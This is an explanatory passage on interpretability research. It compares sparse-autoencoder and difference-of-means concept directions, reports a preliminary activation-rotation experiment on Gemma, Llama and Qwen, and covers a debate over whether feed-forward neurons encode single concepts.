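A sparse autoencoder has one vector for reading a feature and another for writing it back. Wu and colleagues used the reading vector for detection and the writing vector for steering. For the difference of means, they used a single vector for both tasks, so its results don't support a general rule that separate vectors work better. A model may still store and read a feature along different directions.

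Two details of the training data could affect couplings measured with the directions that Wu and colleagues released. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts that express a concept, while the Gemma models wrote the others, so each difference of means may include a contrast between two writing styles. GPT-4o mini also wrote the difficult negatives, which make it harder to score well on style alone. The concepts also share their negative training texts, which would make the directions for unrelated concepts look coupled, as a shared neutral group would.

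### Which directions the model reacts to

Another way to compare directions is to push an activation along each one and measure how large the push must be before later layers react. Most small pushes have little effect. If a model suppresses noise but responds to its own features, a push along a real feature should take effect at a smaller size than a push along an arbitrary direction.

A preliminary experiment in 2026 tested this on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-1.7B, which is just above the small range. The differences of means came from 30 matched prompts per group and covered English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell, and male to female. Each push turned the last token's activation towards a direction while keeping its length constant:

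h(θ) = |h| × (cos θ × ĥ + sin θ × v)

Here ĥ is the original activation scaled to length 1, v is the part of the chosen direction perpendicular to ĥ, also scaled to length 1, and θ is the angle of the turn. The pushes were in layer 2 of Gemma and Llama and in layer 7 of Qwen. The response was the distance between the changed and unchanged activations at the second-to-last layer.

Pushing activations along differences of means produced a response at much smaller angles than pushing them along random directions. The random directions were differences between the activations of two arbitrary web texts, which are a fairer comparison than vectors of random numbers. Directions from sparse autoencoders mostly behaved like the random ones, whether the features were active on the original text or on text from the other group. The results held for other measures of the response and for pushes that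 also changed the activation's length.

In Qwen, turning English activations about 20 degrees towards Mandarin made roughly 80% of the output tokens Mandarin, so the turn did more than disrupt the output. But an early response doesn't prove that a direction represents a single concept. The English and Mandarin prompts ended in different tokens, and at layer 2 much of the difference between their activations may still reflect those tokens. A direction that combines language, script and word identity could produce a strong response by changing all three at once.

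Researchers could also look for concept directions by starting with the model's neurons. A neuron in a layer's feed-forward part reads the residual stream along one fixed vector and writes to it along another. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by the company Goodfire in October 2026, argues that researchers can study these neurons directly because most of them don't mix unrelated concepts, contrary to what the field had believed. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, though the figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. In GPT-2 XL, the estimate was about 70% of 500 sampled neurons, compared with 1.7% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The newsletter thezvi warns against comparing the 1.7% and 90% figures directly. *Language Model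 Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides separate support, finding that feed-forward neurons give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that Cammarata's essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and he doubts that explanations of neurons can be guaranteed complete, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports. In GPT-2 small, an experimenter could look for neurons whose writing vectors lie close to the currency direction, but with 36,864 neurons, the best match would have a cosine of about 0.15 by chance.
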